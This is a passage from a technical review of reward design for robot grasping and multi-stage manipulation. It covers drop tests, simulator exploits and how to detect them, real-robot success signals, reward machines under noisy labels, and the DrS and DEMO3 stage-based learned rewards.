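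*Closing the Reality Gap* describes a similar problem in a task where a robot hand rotates a cube. If the reward only measures the error, the policy can learn to hold the cube still, because moving it risks a penalty for letting it drift. The paper's remedy is to combine rotation and position in one reward and add a large bonus for reaching each target.

### Drop tests

A *drop test* pushes or pulls on the object and checks whether it stays in the hand. *Leveraging Contact Forces for Learning to Grasp* (Merzić, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2018) used one to train a simulated three-fingered hand. After the policy has controlled the fingers for 10 seconds, the simulator pushes the object upwards with a force of 12 N for half a second, then downwards with the same force for another half second. The grasp passes if the object stays within 2.5 cm of its earlier position. Gravity is off in these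 experiments, so a loose 0.5 kg object would end the test 6 m away.

The test adds a tenth to the simulated time and requires a strong grip. In a two-finger grasp with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger would have to press with 12 N to withstand the test force, more than twice what it takes to hold a 0.5 kg object against gravity. A policy trained this way will tend to squeeze harder than necessary, which could damage a fragile object. The force also acts along only one line, so the test barely checks whether the object could slip out sideways.

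Many attempts fail the drop test, which limits its use as the only reward. A hand that closed with constant force at its joints passed at 22% to 57% of the starting positions, depending on the object. Merzić and colleagues trained a separate policy for each starting position, and with contact sensing these passed in 37% to 91% of cases. Because the test also gives only one result per episode, they combined it with five other reward terms, including one for bringing more parts of the hand into contact with the object. The drop test had the largest weight, which limits what a policy can gain by touching the object without holding it.

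This version of the test could miss the pinned ball, because the table would support the ball against the downward push and a gripper pressing down hard enough would resist the upward one. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DASH*, used a variant that avoids this problem. They trained the arm and hand of a simulated human, and around the end of each training episode they removed the table and pulled the object down for about 0.4 seconds. They applied a penalty of 15 for every control step in which the hand had dropped the object. They found that this made learning more sample-efficient than rewarding the object's final height or *force closure*, a geometric criterion for whether the contacts can resist a push from any direction.

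*Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) also removes the table after the grasp, but describes this as part of evaluation. A test used only for evaluation can't guide the policy during training, but the policy also can't adapt to the test's weaknesses. To get both training guidance and a test the policy hasn't adapted to, a designer can train with one disturbance and evaluate with another, such as a sideways push.

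A drop test checks the grasp under the simulator's own physics. It would detect a pinned ball if the table were removed, but not a gripper that had passed through a rigid object and now held it firmly. A pinch that relies on unrealistically high friction would fail only if the added force exceeded what that friction can support.

### Hold times

A hold time excludes brief false positives but not pinning, since a gripper can press a ball against a table indefinitely. It helps more when combined with a lift. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) requires contact on both sides of a mug's handle, then a lift of at least 10 cm, and a hold of 1 second after the contact check.

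There is no standard hold duration. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, cites one paper that requires a hold of 0.5 seconds and another that requires 20 seconds. At 20 steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 0.5 seconds keeps 90% of its value, while one that arrives after 20 seconds keeps 2%. The 20-second hold also wouldn't have fitted in the episodes of Popov and colleagues, which lasted 7.5 seconds. Short holds are therefore more practical in a training reward, and long ones in an evaluation.

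### Penalties on contact force

Iqbal and colleagues responded to the snapping gripper by penalising contact forces on the fingertips before the grasp attempt. Pressing down on the object then reduced the reward, even if it led to a successful lift. The policies were trained entirely in simulation, and on the real robot they later succeeded in 33% to 100% of grasps, depending on the object and direction. These grasps can't have depended on the simulator fault, because the real fingers couldn't snap through anything.

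The penalty was easy to apply because the grasp attempt always came after the fifth move. If the policy decides when to close the gripper, the designer needs another rule for when the approach ends and the grasp begins, because a penalty that continues into the grasp will discourage grasping.

Some tasks also require force before a grasp. In *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained an arm to push a wide box against a wall and tilt it up so that a gripper could grasp it. A general penalty on contact force would discourage pressing the object against a surface, which is the skill the policy is supposed to learn.

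### Changing the physics

*Randomised physics* varies quantities such as mass and friction between episodes, so a trick that depends on one particular value sometimes fails. It is a weaker defence against tricks that work over a range of values. To transfer a policy to a real robot, Sun and colleagues used a default friction coefficient of 0.4 and, with a probability of 25%, replaced it with a random value between 0.2 and 0.8. A trick that needs a coefficient of at least 0.4 would still work in about 92% of these episodes. Randomising every episode over the same range would reduce this to 67%.

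Wider randomisation reduces the reward a policy can get from tricks, but it also makes some good grasps fail, so the policy may learn more slowly or squeeze harder than necessary. It also does little about faults that are present at every setting. For example, if fingers can pass through objects, they can probably do so at any friction setting.

*Closing the Reality Gap* combines randomisation with a different task. The hand stays fixed with its palm facing up and has to catch falling objects that vary in mass, size, shape and friction. Gravity brings the object to the hand, so there is no approach phase in which the policy could discover tricks, and the setup favours grasps that enclose the object. But the policy doesn't learn to approach an object or pick it up from a table. An object can also rest on an open palm, so checking that it hasn't fallen wouldn't be enough to confirm a grasp.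 The paper also rewards the policy for applying particular finger torques and contact forces.

Testing the policy in a second physics engine can reveal that it depends on the first, as it did for the catching hand trained only on palm distance. But the test has to include the part of the task where the policy might be exploiting the first engine. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* moved its policy from PhysX to Newton, but used simplified shapes for the finger pads and the mug handle and a standard lifting motion after contact. This tests whether the policy can approach the handle and close the gripper at the right time, but not whether the original lift depended on the friction in PhysX.

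Fixing the physics engine is better if someone can find the fault. Zhou and colleagues traced the false overlaps to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. With a smaller threshold, the policy they tested succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and none contained an ejection.

Adjusting the general settings was less reliable. In a test without a robot, PhysX threw the can out of the basket from 91% of starting poses. More solver iterations hardly changed this rate and nearly doubled the can's exit speed. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies to 0.1 m/s stopped the ejections. But when Zhou and colleagues kept a limit on this speed throughout new episodes with a robot, success on another basket task fell from 87.5% to 50% for one policy and from 95% to 45.5% for another.

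A designer can also monitor the physics and discard suspicious episodes. Zhou and colleagues built a monitor that flags objects whose speed jumps just after a contact, unless gravity or a push from the robot can explain the jump. It adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing time to each 4 ms simulation step, or roughly two to three seconds for every simulated second. This is acceptable in an evaluation but slow for training. Popov and colleagues needed 10 million control steps for stacking, which is nearly six days of simulated time, so monitoring all of them in a single process would add 11 to 17 days.

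*Penetration depth*, the distance by which two bodies overlap, is also useful to monitor. A gripper that snaps through an object should produce a large value. Abuelsamen found that where papers report penetration at all, they don't measure it in the physics that produced the motion, so such faults could go unnoticed. However, the normal depth depends on how soft the designer has made the contacts, so a limit has to suit the simulator. The reported depth can also be wrong. In the basket task, a limit of a few millimetres would have flagged cans that the robot had placed correctly.

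### Watching videos

Watching video is the simplest way to find exploits that nobody has thought of. A person can see immediately that an arm is flipping a brick or kicking a door, whereas the designer of an automatic test has to anticipate the behaviour. Nobody can watch days of training, but a random sample of 60 episodes has a 95% chance of including a trick that appears in 5% of all episodes. Watching the episodes with the highest rewards is often more efficient, because a successful exploit should be among them.

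It also helps to know which part of the reward an episode earned. Sun and colleagues regularly checked the individual terms of their reward to prevent exploitation. In the pick-and-place example, a recording that displays the stage number would show stage 1 while the pinned ball is still on the table.

Some physics faults don't show up on video. The ejections that Zhou and colleagues studied begin within a single physics step, between two camera frames, so a recording shows the can flying but not what caused it to. Unrealistic friction is even harder to see, because a pinch that would slip on a real robot looks the same as one that would hold.

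## Obtaining the stage signal on a real robot

The usual defence of privileged stage indicators is that they are needed only during training. Mu and colleagues add that cost and safety often make training directly on hardware impractical, so training in simulation and transferring the policy is more common.

### Where the training-only defence stops

Robots that learn on hardware have no simulator state from which to read the stage. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a grasping policy on 580,000 attempts that seven real arms made over about 800 robot hours, and used simulation only for prototyping. Every attempt needed a reward, but there was no physics engine to supply it. Fine-tuning a simulator-trained policy on a real arm raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

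Scoring real trials also requires a test for success, which often has to differ from the simulator's. In *DISF* (2025), a method for planning grasps, a simulated grasp succeeded if the lifted object was within 6 cm of its expected position and had turned by less than 30°. Such accurate object poses were hard to obtain on the real arm, so a real grasp succeeded if the gripper still had something between its fingers. An object that rotated 90° in the grip would fail in the simulator but pass on the robot, so a difference between the two success rates partly reflects the change of test.

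A policy can also have trouble after training if its observations don't reveal the stage. Suppose the pick-and-place arm's only observations are images in which the gripper hides the object. The arm should continue if it has grasped the object and try again if it hasn't, but the two situations look the same. Even if the simulator rewards each one correctly, the policy will only learn the action that works best on average.

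Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, prove that telling a policy which events have truly occurred doesn't change what the best policy can achieve if it observes the full state, but can if it observes only part of the state. In their counterexample, two states look identical but have different correct actions. A policy that knows which state it is in receives a reward of 1 at every step, while one that has to guess averages 0.5.

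Adding the right sensor readings to the policy's observations can raise its success rate. In simulated experiments by Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, a policy that saw only the camera image reached 81% grasp success after a million training steps. A policy that also received the gripper's height and whether it was open or closed, both of which a real arm can measure, reached 95%.

### Gripper opening and motor current

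The simplest grasp check on a two-finger gripper is to close it and measure how far apart the fingers are. If they stop before they meet, something is probably between them. The robots in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) used this test, which worked for large objects but could miss small or thin ones.

In *DISF*, the robot lifts the object and then commands the gripper to close again. The grasp counts as a success if the fingers are more than 3 mm apart one second later. The second command is needed because the planner closes the gripper only to a chosen width, where an empty gripper would also stop. Lifting first also excludes a ball that the gripper has only pinned to the table. The test would reject a well-grasped sheet of card 1 mm thick, and it doesn't show which object the gripper is holding or how firmly.

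Motor current rises when a motor has to push harder, so it can show when a finger meets resistance. *OPENGRASP-LITE Version 1.0* (2024) reports grasping tests with a robot hand in which the current indicated a contact involving the thumb and ring finger that the tactile sensors missed. The current fell to 0 A once the motors stopped, although the hand was still holding the object. The hand's drive can't turn backwards under load, so it keeps its grip without power. A grasp check that required a minimum current at every step would therefore stop reporting a grasp just after the grasp was complete. Current also can't distinguish the object from the table, because either can stop a finger.

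### Force and tactile sensors

Force sensors can label large numbers of grasps without human help. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), the robot raised the object 20 cm, then used the gripper's force reading to label the attempt a success or failure. The robot in *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019) used its gripper's built-in force sensor to collect 23,000 labelled attempts in 60 hours, or about one every nine seconds. It trained only on wooden cylinders, which makes it easier to choose a force threshold than with objects of many weights and materials.

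The DrS grasp rule, which requires a non-zero impulse at both fingers, would not work on hardware as written because a real sensor, unlike a simulator, almost never reads exactly zero when nothing is touching. Its reading also drifts, changing slowly while the force stays the same. *DISF* gives drift and noise as reasons for measuring the gripper's opening instead. A higher threshold deals with small errors, but an empty gripper can still pass the test if its fingers press against each other. Checking both force and opening would exclude that case.

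Tactile sensors show where on the finger a contact is, which a single force reading doesn't. But they detect contact only where they cover the finger, which may be why the robot hand's tactile sensors missed a contact that appeared in the motor current.

### Visual markers and tracking

A camera can estimate an object's pose from a printed marker attached to it, or by tracking the object's shape. This is the closest replacement for the simulator's poses, and it can show which object has moved. But the gripper tends to hide the object just when the stage changes, and every object needs a marker or a model of its shape.

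Pose estimates are more useful for stage indicators based on position than for those based on speed. An error of a few millimetres hardly affects whether an object is within 2.5 cm of the goal. Speed is harder to measure because it is calculated from the difference between successive estimates. At 30 frames per second, an error of 1 mm between two frames looks like a speed of 3 cm/s, which is the limit for "still" in the pick-and-place example. Measuring over half a second reduces this false speed to 2 mm/s but delays the signal.

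### Before-and-after images

A camera can also detect a grasp without recognising the object. After each attempt, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues moved the arm out of view and photographed the bin. The robot then opened its gripper over the bin to drop anything it held, and the camera took a second picture. The two pictures were nearly identical unless the gripper had been holding an object, so the attempt earned a reward when the difference exceeded a threshold.

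The researchers examined 28 grasps that the test had marked as failures and found that three had succeeded. The test can miss small objects, which change few pixels. The policy still reached a success rate of 96%, so it evidently tolerated some false negatives. The researchers don't report a similar check of the attempts marked as successes, so the false-positive rate is unknown. A change in the lighting, or a loose object that rolled in the time between the two pictures, could produce a false positive.

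The test also interrupts the task, because the robot has to drop the object to confirm that it was holding one. That is acceptable at the end of a grasping episode, but the test can't signal when a pick-and-place policy should start carrying the object.

Comparing pixels also doesn't show whether food has landed on a plate or next to it. For tasks like this, *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) uses a success classifier trained on the final image of each episode. Users provided paired examples of successes and near misses so that the classifier would not rely on the background or the user's hands. It still made mistakes in situations the robot reached later, so the researchers kept labelling new images, eventually about 5,000 per task.

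### A person pressing a key

A person can watch the robot and press a key whenever it completes a stage. This works for stages that are hard to define in code, and the observer can walk around the table to see behind the gripper. But a weak grasp can look firm in person, just as it can on video, and people get tired. Watching all the data collection for *QT-Opt* would have taken 800 hours.

Key presses are also late. If the person takes half a second to react and the policy acts 20 times a second, the reward arrives ten steps after the action that triggered it. Someone can correct the delay in a recording, so key presses suit evaluation and labelling better than live rewards.

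### How many false successes the robot's own sensors can find

When a simple check wrongly reports success, other data from the same episode may reveal the mistake. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested this on two simulated tasks for a pair of ALOHA robot arms, transferring a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. A scripted controller performed both tasks while Bedi varied the object's starting pose and friction, so some attempts failed for physical reasons.

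Bedi used a rough check on the simulated robot's own measurements in place of a real robot's success report, and kept 500 episodes per task that passed it. The simulator's object poses showed that 47.6% of these cube transfers and 31.8% of the insertions had failed. These percentages depend on the chosen disturbances and on how loose the check was, so they aren't estimates for real robots.

Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used *proprioception*, a robot's measurements of its own body, in the form of 39 statistics on arm joint velocities. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position, and area in pixels in the final camera image. The table shows the results on 150 test episodes per task.

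| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint velocities | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| | Final image | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion | Joint velocities | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| | Final image | 93.8% | 99.0% |

For insertion, the scores correspond to 31 and 45 of 48 false successes, a clear difference even in a small test with one random seed. Adding force measurements to the joint velocities made no measurable difference. The image detector had easy conditions, since it could find the object by its colour in clean, rendered images.

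Bedi considers the joint-velocity scores optimistic because they depend on differences of about one part in a thousand. In the first 100 steps of the cube transfer, the average feature value was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The two groups were still about one standard deviation apart, because a simulator without sensor noise produces almost identical episodes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the feature's value would reduce that separation to about 0.12 standard deviations.

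The difference between the averages grows from one part in a thousand to 3.6% in the next 100 steps, where 1% noise would barely affect the separation. Bedi didn't test the detectors with added noise, so it is unclear how much of their performance they would keep on a real robot.

The scripted controller also made insertion failures easier to detect. It steers towards the peg's true position, so the joint movements partly reveal where the peg started, and that starting position correlates with whether the insertion succeeds. A learned policy might not produce the same pattern.

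### Treating an uncertain stage as certain

Because all of these signals can be wrong, a designer has to decide how to use an uncertain reading. Some relevant research concerns *reward machines*, which represent a task as a set of stages with rules for moving between them. A *labelling function*, which does the same job as a set of stage indicators, detects events such as "object grasped", and these events determine the current stage.

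Li and colleagues compared several ways of tracking the stage when the labels are uncertain. The simplest, called Naive, rounds each probability to yes or no. In one test, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot. A nearby cell contained worthless iron pyrite, but the robot's model gave it a 60% chance of being gold. The policy typically dug there and went straight to the depot. In another test, a simulated vehicle learned to reverse through a traffic light. Its forward-facing camera couldn't see the light, and the estimated probability of red was below 50%, so the tracker recorded no violation.

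The policies in these experiments failed because rounding had removed the difference between a likely event and a certain one. They weren't exploiting a faulty reward, since the rewards were always correct during training. In pick-and-place, the same rounding could send an empty gripper to the goal, because each new stage estimate builds on the last.

A tracker that keeps the probabilities can still be wrong if it treats repeated readings as independent. Li and colleagues describe a cell with a 30% chance of containing gold. After k digs, such a tracker calculates the chance of having found gold as 1 − 0.7^k, which is 51% after two digs, although digging again in the same cell can't reveal anything new. The policy learned to dig repeatedly in the same place. Similarly, if a camera can't see behind the gripper and the estimated chance of a grasp is 30% in every frame, the tracker would raise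 the estimate to 99.9% after 20 frames. A hold time wouldn't prevent this, because the error lasts as long as the view is blocked.

The best method in the comparison estimates the stage from the whole history of observations, which lets it learn that repeated readings are related. It performed about as well as a policy with access to the true labels. But outside the gold-digging test, its models learned from 2,000 episodes per task labelled with the true stage. A simulator can supply these labels, but someone would have to produce them for a real robot.

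Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the reward machine from noisy labels. They use Bayes' rule to turn sensor outputs into probabilities that account for how common an event is. For example, if only 5% of states are real grasps, and a sensor detects 90% of them but wrongly reports a grasp in 10% of other states, a positive reading is correct just 32% of the time. Their method also uses the probability of each stage to provide extra rewards, and it performed comparably to methods with handwritten reward machines.

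Li and colleagues tested their methods in grid worlds and on a simulated robot car, not on manipulation. In the car task, touching a pillar of a given colour, even the Naive policy did well. Most of the uncertainty arose near the distance at which a pillar counted as reached, and the car could remove that uncertainty by driving closer. A robot arm can do something similar by lifting the object and closing the gripper again before it moves on to the next stage.

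## Learning the reward inside each stage while the simulator names the stage

DrS ("dense reward learning from stages") keeps the semi-sparse reward, whose stage number comes from the simulator, and uses trained networks to add guidance within each stage.

Mu and colleagues first train a policy on training objects and learn the reward at the same time. They then freeze the reward and use it to train a new policy from scratch on different objects. Reusing the reward this way rules out the best-known method for learning a reward from demonstrations.

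### Why an imitation discriminator can't be reused

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy and a discriminator network against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish states in expert demonstrations from states the policy visits. The policy receives more reward the more its states look like the expert's.

Suppose a state s has frequency p(s) in the demonstrations and q(s) in the policy's own data, and that training uses equal amounts of both. If D(s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that s came from a demonstration, the state contributes

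−p(s) log D(s) − q(s) log(1 − D(s))

to the loss. This is smallest at

D(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)).

For example, states with the fingers around the object might make up 20% of the demonstrations but only 1% of an early policy's data. The discriminator then outputs 0.2/0.21 = 0.95 for them, which encourages the policy to put its fingers there. Once the policy matches the expert, both frequencies are 20% and the output is 0.5. The same happens for every other state the policy and expert share, so the final discriminator gives a new policy no useful guidance.

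An untrained policy will also visit many states that neither the expert nor the finished policy visits, and the discriminator's output is arbitrary in those states. Saving a discriminator from earlier in training doesn't solve the problem, because it would only separate the demonstrations from the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

### Success against failure

DrS keeps the discriminator but changes the labels. In a task with one stage, the simulator's success signal labels successful trajectories as positive data and failed ones as negative. The formula for D(s) is the same, but p(s) is now the state's frequency in successful trajectories and q(s) its frequency in failed ones.

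The positive and negative sets stay separate as the policy improves. In DrS, a successful trajectory joins the positive data, whereas GAIL treats all of the policy's trajectories as negative, however good they are. DrS also keeps the failures from early in training, so the discriminator still has negative examples to compare with the successes. A state with the fingers around the object can therefore keep its score of 0.95 after the policy has learned to reach it every time.

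The labels are coarse because each one applies to a whole trajectory. Aimless movements count as positive if the arm eventually succeeds, and good states count as negative if the arm drops the object at the end. The discriminator averages over many trajectories, so a state scores well if it is more common in successes than in failures, whether or not it contributed to success.

Mu and colleagues derive a stronger result for a simple case with one stage, a finite number of states and actions, no randomness, and a policy that has converged to the optimum. In every state, the best action then gets a higher learned reward than any worse action, so a robot could solve the task by always choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. They argue that worse actions appear only in failed trajectories. That can be true only after the early successes, which usually include detours, are no longer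 stored. Mu and colleagues warn against extending the result to manipulation, where states are continuous and full convergence can take a very long time.

### One discriminator for each stage

For a task with several stages, DrS trains a separate stage discriminator f_k for each unfinished stage k. It first gives every trajectory τ a stage index, which is the highest stage that any of its states reaches:

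StageIndex(τ) = max_i StageIndex(s_i).

Each trajectory then goes into the stage buffer with that number. The discriminator f_k takes its positive data from the buffers above k and its negative data from buffer k and those below it. The pick-and-place example has four buffers and three discriminators:

| Highest stage reached | f_0 | f_1 | f_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, never grasped the object | Negative | Negative | Negative |
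| 1, grasped it | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| 2, brought it to the goal | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 3, success | Positive | Positive | Positive |

There is no f_3, because no trajectory can get past stage 3. Before training starts, any available demonstrations go into the last buffer, where they count as positive for every discriminator. After that, the learning phase repeats four steps:

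1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store its trajectories in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. Compute each trajectory's stage index and copy the trajectory into the matching stage buffer.
3. For each discriminator, draw positive and negative samples from the stage buffers and update the network to separate them.
4. Draw samples from the replay buffer, compute their rewards with the current discriminators, and update the policy.

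The fourth step recomputes rewards, so the rewards for old experience don't come from outdated discriminators. Mu and colleagues stop training a discriminator once the success rate for its stage is high enough, which saves computing time and, in their experience, makes the reward more robust. Each discriminator has a single hidden layer of 32 units, while the policy network has three layers of 256. They train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that can reuse old experience.

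### The reward formula

The reward for arriving in state s′ at stage k is

R(s′) = k + α tanh(f_k(s′)), with α = 1/3.

Here f_k is the discriminator's raw score, which is positive if the state looks more like states from trajectories that got past stage k and negative if it looks more like states from those that didn't. The tanh function maps this score to between −1 and 1, so the learned part can add or subtract at most 1/3.

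In stage 1, with the object in the gripper, a score of 0.5 gives a reward of about 1.15 and a score of −2 gives about 0.68. In stage 0, even a score of 2 gives only about 0.32. Any α below 1/2 would keep the reward for every state in a later stage above the reward for every state in an earlier one. With α = 1/3, the gap is at least 1/3.

The success state has the highest reward, so Mu and colleagues argue that their reward always encourages the policy to reach success. However, reaching success does not necessarily give the highest discounted return. Suppose the arm is holding the object in a position with a reward of 1.33, the maximum for stage 1. With γ = 0.8, staying there forever gives a return of 6.7. If the only way forward takes six steps at the stage's minimum reward of 0.67, followed by success at 3 per step, moving on gives a return of 6.4, so the best policy would stay where it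 is.

That is a worst case, since a discriminator should give good scores to states on a route that often leads to success. It could still happen on a new object if the right movement looks unlike anything in the training data.

### A false grasp still counts as a stage

DrS takes the stage index k from the simulator both when it learns a reward and when it reuses one, and it never uses the trained discriminators to check k. In Mu and colleagues' published code, the script for reusing a reward loads those discriminators but still requires the number of stages and a version of the task made for DrS.

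When the gripper from the earlier example pins a ball to the table and passes the grasp check, the simulator reports stage 1, so the policy immediately earns at least 0.67. During the learning phase, the trajectory also goes into buffer 1 and becomes positive data for f_0. As a result, f_0, which should teach the arm to approach the ball for a grasp, also gives higher scores to the movements that lead to the pin.

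The same trajectory is negative data for f_1, because the arm never gets the ball to the goal, and this partly corrects the error. If f_1 learns to give the pin a score of −2, the pin's reward is 0.68 instead of the 1 it would be under a semi-sparse reward. But this is still twice the highest reward possible in stage 0.

The correction can matter a lot for a policy that is already stuck. In the earlier calculation with γ = 0.8, continuing to pin was worth 5 and letting go to do the real task was worth 2.0. Suppose the DrS scores are −2 for the pin, 2 while the arm lets go and grasps the ball again, and 0.5 while it carries the ball. Pinning is then worth 3.4 and the real task 3.3. However, a score of 2 for letting go is optimistic, because few successful trajectories include that movement. With a score of 0, the real task is worth only 2.2.

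The discriminators no longer change during reuse. If a new object allows a false grasp that never occurred with the training objects, f_1 has no negative examples of it, so its score for that grasp could be anything. The policy gets the full stage reward for the false grasp, and nothing in DrS will reduce it. Yang and colleagues get the stage number from images and add a separate network that must confirm a stable grasp before the number can rise.

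Mu and colleagues suggest that a language model could divide a task into stages and write the indicators. When they tried using ChatGPT for the division, its stages were close to their own. Using a language model would save some of the remaining work, but generated code that reads contacts and poses can be wrong in the same ways as handwritten code.

### Results on new objects

Mu and colleagues tested DrS on three groups of ManiSkill tasks, with no overlap between the training and test objects.

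| Task | Training objects | Test objects | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 74 | About 1,600 | 100 |
| Turn faucet | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Open cabinet door | 4 | 6 | 200 |

Across five random seeds, new policies trained on the test objects learned faster and reached higher final success with the DrS reward than with the semi-sparse reward on all three tasks. The DrS reward performed about as well as ManiSkill's handwritten dense reward on pick-and-place and faucets, but not on cabinet doors.

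The pick-and-place result is the strongest evidence that the reward transfers, because the test set is large and comes from a different collection of objects. The test on six cabinet doors is much weaker. The stage indicators also had to work on all the new objects, and they could because a rule about contact between two fingers and an object doesn't depend on the object's shape.

The semi-sparse reward is the fairest comparison because it uses the same stage indicators. DrS still had an advantage, since its reward already contained information from the demonstrations and from practice on the training objects. The comparison therefore shows how useful a finished reward is for new objects, but not that DrS needs less training overall.

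Two other learned rewards, ORIL and VICE-RAQ, never produced a success. ORIL learns from a fixed dataset to distinguish successful trajectories from random ones, and Mu and colleagues attribute its failure to policies easily exploiting flaws in such a reward. VICE-RAQ, which classifies states as successful or not, failed even on the training objects, although it could check the true success condition without limit. Mu and colleagues suspect that it gave too little guidance early in training, when almost every state is far from success.

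These zeros are weaker evidence about the discriminators than they seem, because neither method had access to the intermediate stages. When Mu and colleagues removed the intermediate stages from DrS in pick-and-place, its reward also failed to train policies on new objects.

The learning phase also produces a policy, which could be reused along with the reward. Mu and colleagues tried fine-tuning this policy on the new pick-and-place objects. It improved quickly at first with every reward, but the DrS reward gave the best final result, slightly ahead of the handwritten one. Results with the semi-sparse reward varied widely between seeds. A good starting policy therefore reduces the need for a dense reward but does not remove it.

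Reusing the reward makes most sense when the old policy can't work. Mu and colleagues give the example of replacing a two-finger gripper with a three-finger one, which changes the actions available to the policy. They didn't test this, and their manipulation tasks vary only the object. Their closest test was a simple navigation task in which they moved the gates between rooms. The old policy would have headed for the wrong places, but a new policy trained with the old reward learned to reach the goal.

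### Which parts of DrS matter

Mu and colleagues also varied the design of DrS, using pick-and-place for all of these tests.

The reward failed with only one stage. With two stages instead of three, it still worked on new objects, but policies learned more slowly. Of the two-stage versions, keeping a separate stage for coming to rest was slightly better than keeping one for the approach, perhaps because stopping is hard to learn without its own reward.

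Loosening the distance threshold for "object at the goal" from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm made no significant difference to learning, even though a sphere with a radius of 10 cm has 64 times the volume of one with a radius of 2.5 cm. The condition for final success stayed the same, so a trajectory that enters the larger sphere and stops there never succeeds. It becomes negative data for f_2, which can then guide the object the rest of the way.

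Mu and colleagues tested DrS with a stage indicator error that occurs on the way to success. When an object is 8 cm from the goal, the arm only has to keep going. They did not test errors like the one where the arm is pinning a ball and has to undo what it has done, giving up reward while it does so. Their result therefore doesn't show that DrS tolerates errors in stage indicators generally.

Mu and colleagues tested whether the stage numbers alone explain the results by combining an ordinary GAIL reward with the semi-sparse reward at several weightings. The GAIL policy succeeded about as often as the DrS policy on the training objects, but the combined reward failed to train a policy on new objects. The one-stage version of DrS showed the same pattern, so high success during the learning phase is no evidence that a reward can be reused.

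Another variant dropped k from the formula and used the sum of tanh(f_k(s′)) over all stages. This is the only multi-stage version that could be reused without getting the stage from the simulator, but it performed much worse, probably because every discriminator contributes to the reward in every state. Before the arm has touched the object, f_2's score for whether the object is coming to rest is mostly noise, but it counts as much as f_0's score for the approach. The sum also doesn't guarantee that a later stage gets a higher reward than an earlier one.

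Giving the discriminators in DrS a point cloud (a set of 3D points representing the scene) along with the simulator's state produced similar results to giving them the state alone. The learned part of DrS can therefore use data from a depth camera, although the discriminators in this test still received the state.

### DEMO3: the same idea with camera images

*Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents DEMO3, which applies the idea to policies that use only camera images and the robot's own measurements. DEMO3 drops the separate reuse phase and learns the reward while training the policy that will do the task.

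DEMO3 builds on TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a *world model*. An encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent state. Other networks predict how an action will change the latent state and what reward will follow. To choose an action, the robot tries many action sequences in the model and takes the first action of the best one. The stage discriminators in DEMO3 take the latent state as input, and training them also improves the encoder.

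DEMO3's reward has the same form as in DrS, with the discriminator again contributing at most 1/3, but the labels are more precise. For each step, DEMO3 looks up the highest stage the trajectory reaches from that step onwards, and it uses the step to train only the discriminator for the current stage. If an arm grasps an object, drops it and never picks it up again, DrS treats the whole trajectory as positive data for f_0, including the steps after the drop, whereas DEMO3 treats the steps before the grasp as positive for the stage 0 discriminator and the steps after the drop as negative.

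The robot first learns to copy the demonstrations, which gives it a rough initial policy. It then mixes actions from this policy and the planner, and the planner's share rises to 100% over the first 20,000 steps. At first, half of the training data comes from the demonstrations, so that the robot's early failures don't outnumber them.

López Escoriza and colleagues take the stage number from the simulator, using conditions such as "peg grabbed", "peg aligned with hole" and "cube A above cube B". The reward therefore depends on privileged information, such as the positions of objects. They state that they assume no such information, but this is true only of what the policy observes.

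DEMO3 doesn't need the simulator's stage number when it plans, because its world model predicts the whole reward from the latent state. In learning to predict this reward, the model also learns to recognise stages from images. But the simulator supplies the training targets, so the model will also learn to predict a reward for any false grasp that the simulator counts as a grasp.

### How much DEMO3 gains and why

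López Escoriza and colleagues tested DEMO3 on 16 simulated tasks with five seeds each. The table gives average final success rates in percent. Like DEMO3, MoDem combines a world model with demonstrations, but it has no stage discriminators. LaNE rewards the robot for exploring near the demonstrations. The last column is a policy that only copies the demonstrations.

| Tasks | Stages | DEMO3 | MoDem | TD-MPC2 | LaNE | Copying |
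|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, robot arm (5) | 3 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| ManiSkill, humanoid (2) | 3 | 92.0 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 24.0 |
| Meta-World (5) | 2 | 78.0 | 71.4 | 16.0 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| robosuite (4) | 1 | 87.5 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 31.0 |

DEMO3 improves data efficiency over earlier methods by a reported 40% on average, and by 70% on the hardest tasks. The discriminators add little computing time. In robosuite, 100,000 steps took 5.2 hours with DEMO3 and 4.8 hours with plain TD-MPC2.

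The stages can't explain all of the gain, because DEMO3 had its largest lead over MoDem in robosuite, where the only stage indicator was the success signal. López Escoriza and colleagues also found that copying the demonstrations first, and sampling them often, improved results considerably without any learned reward. The discriminators helped most when there were few demonstrations and on tasks where the next stage is hard to reach, such as inserting a peg.

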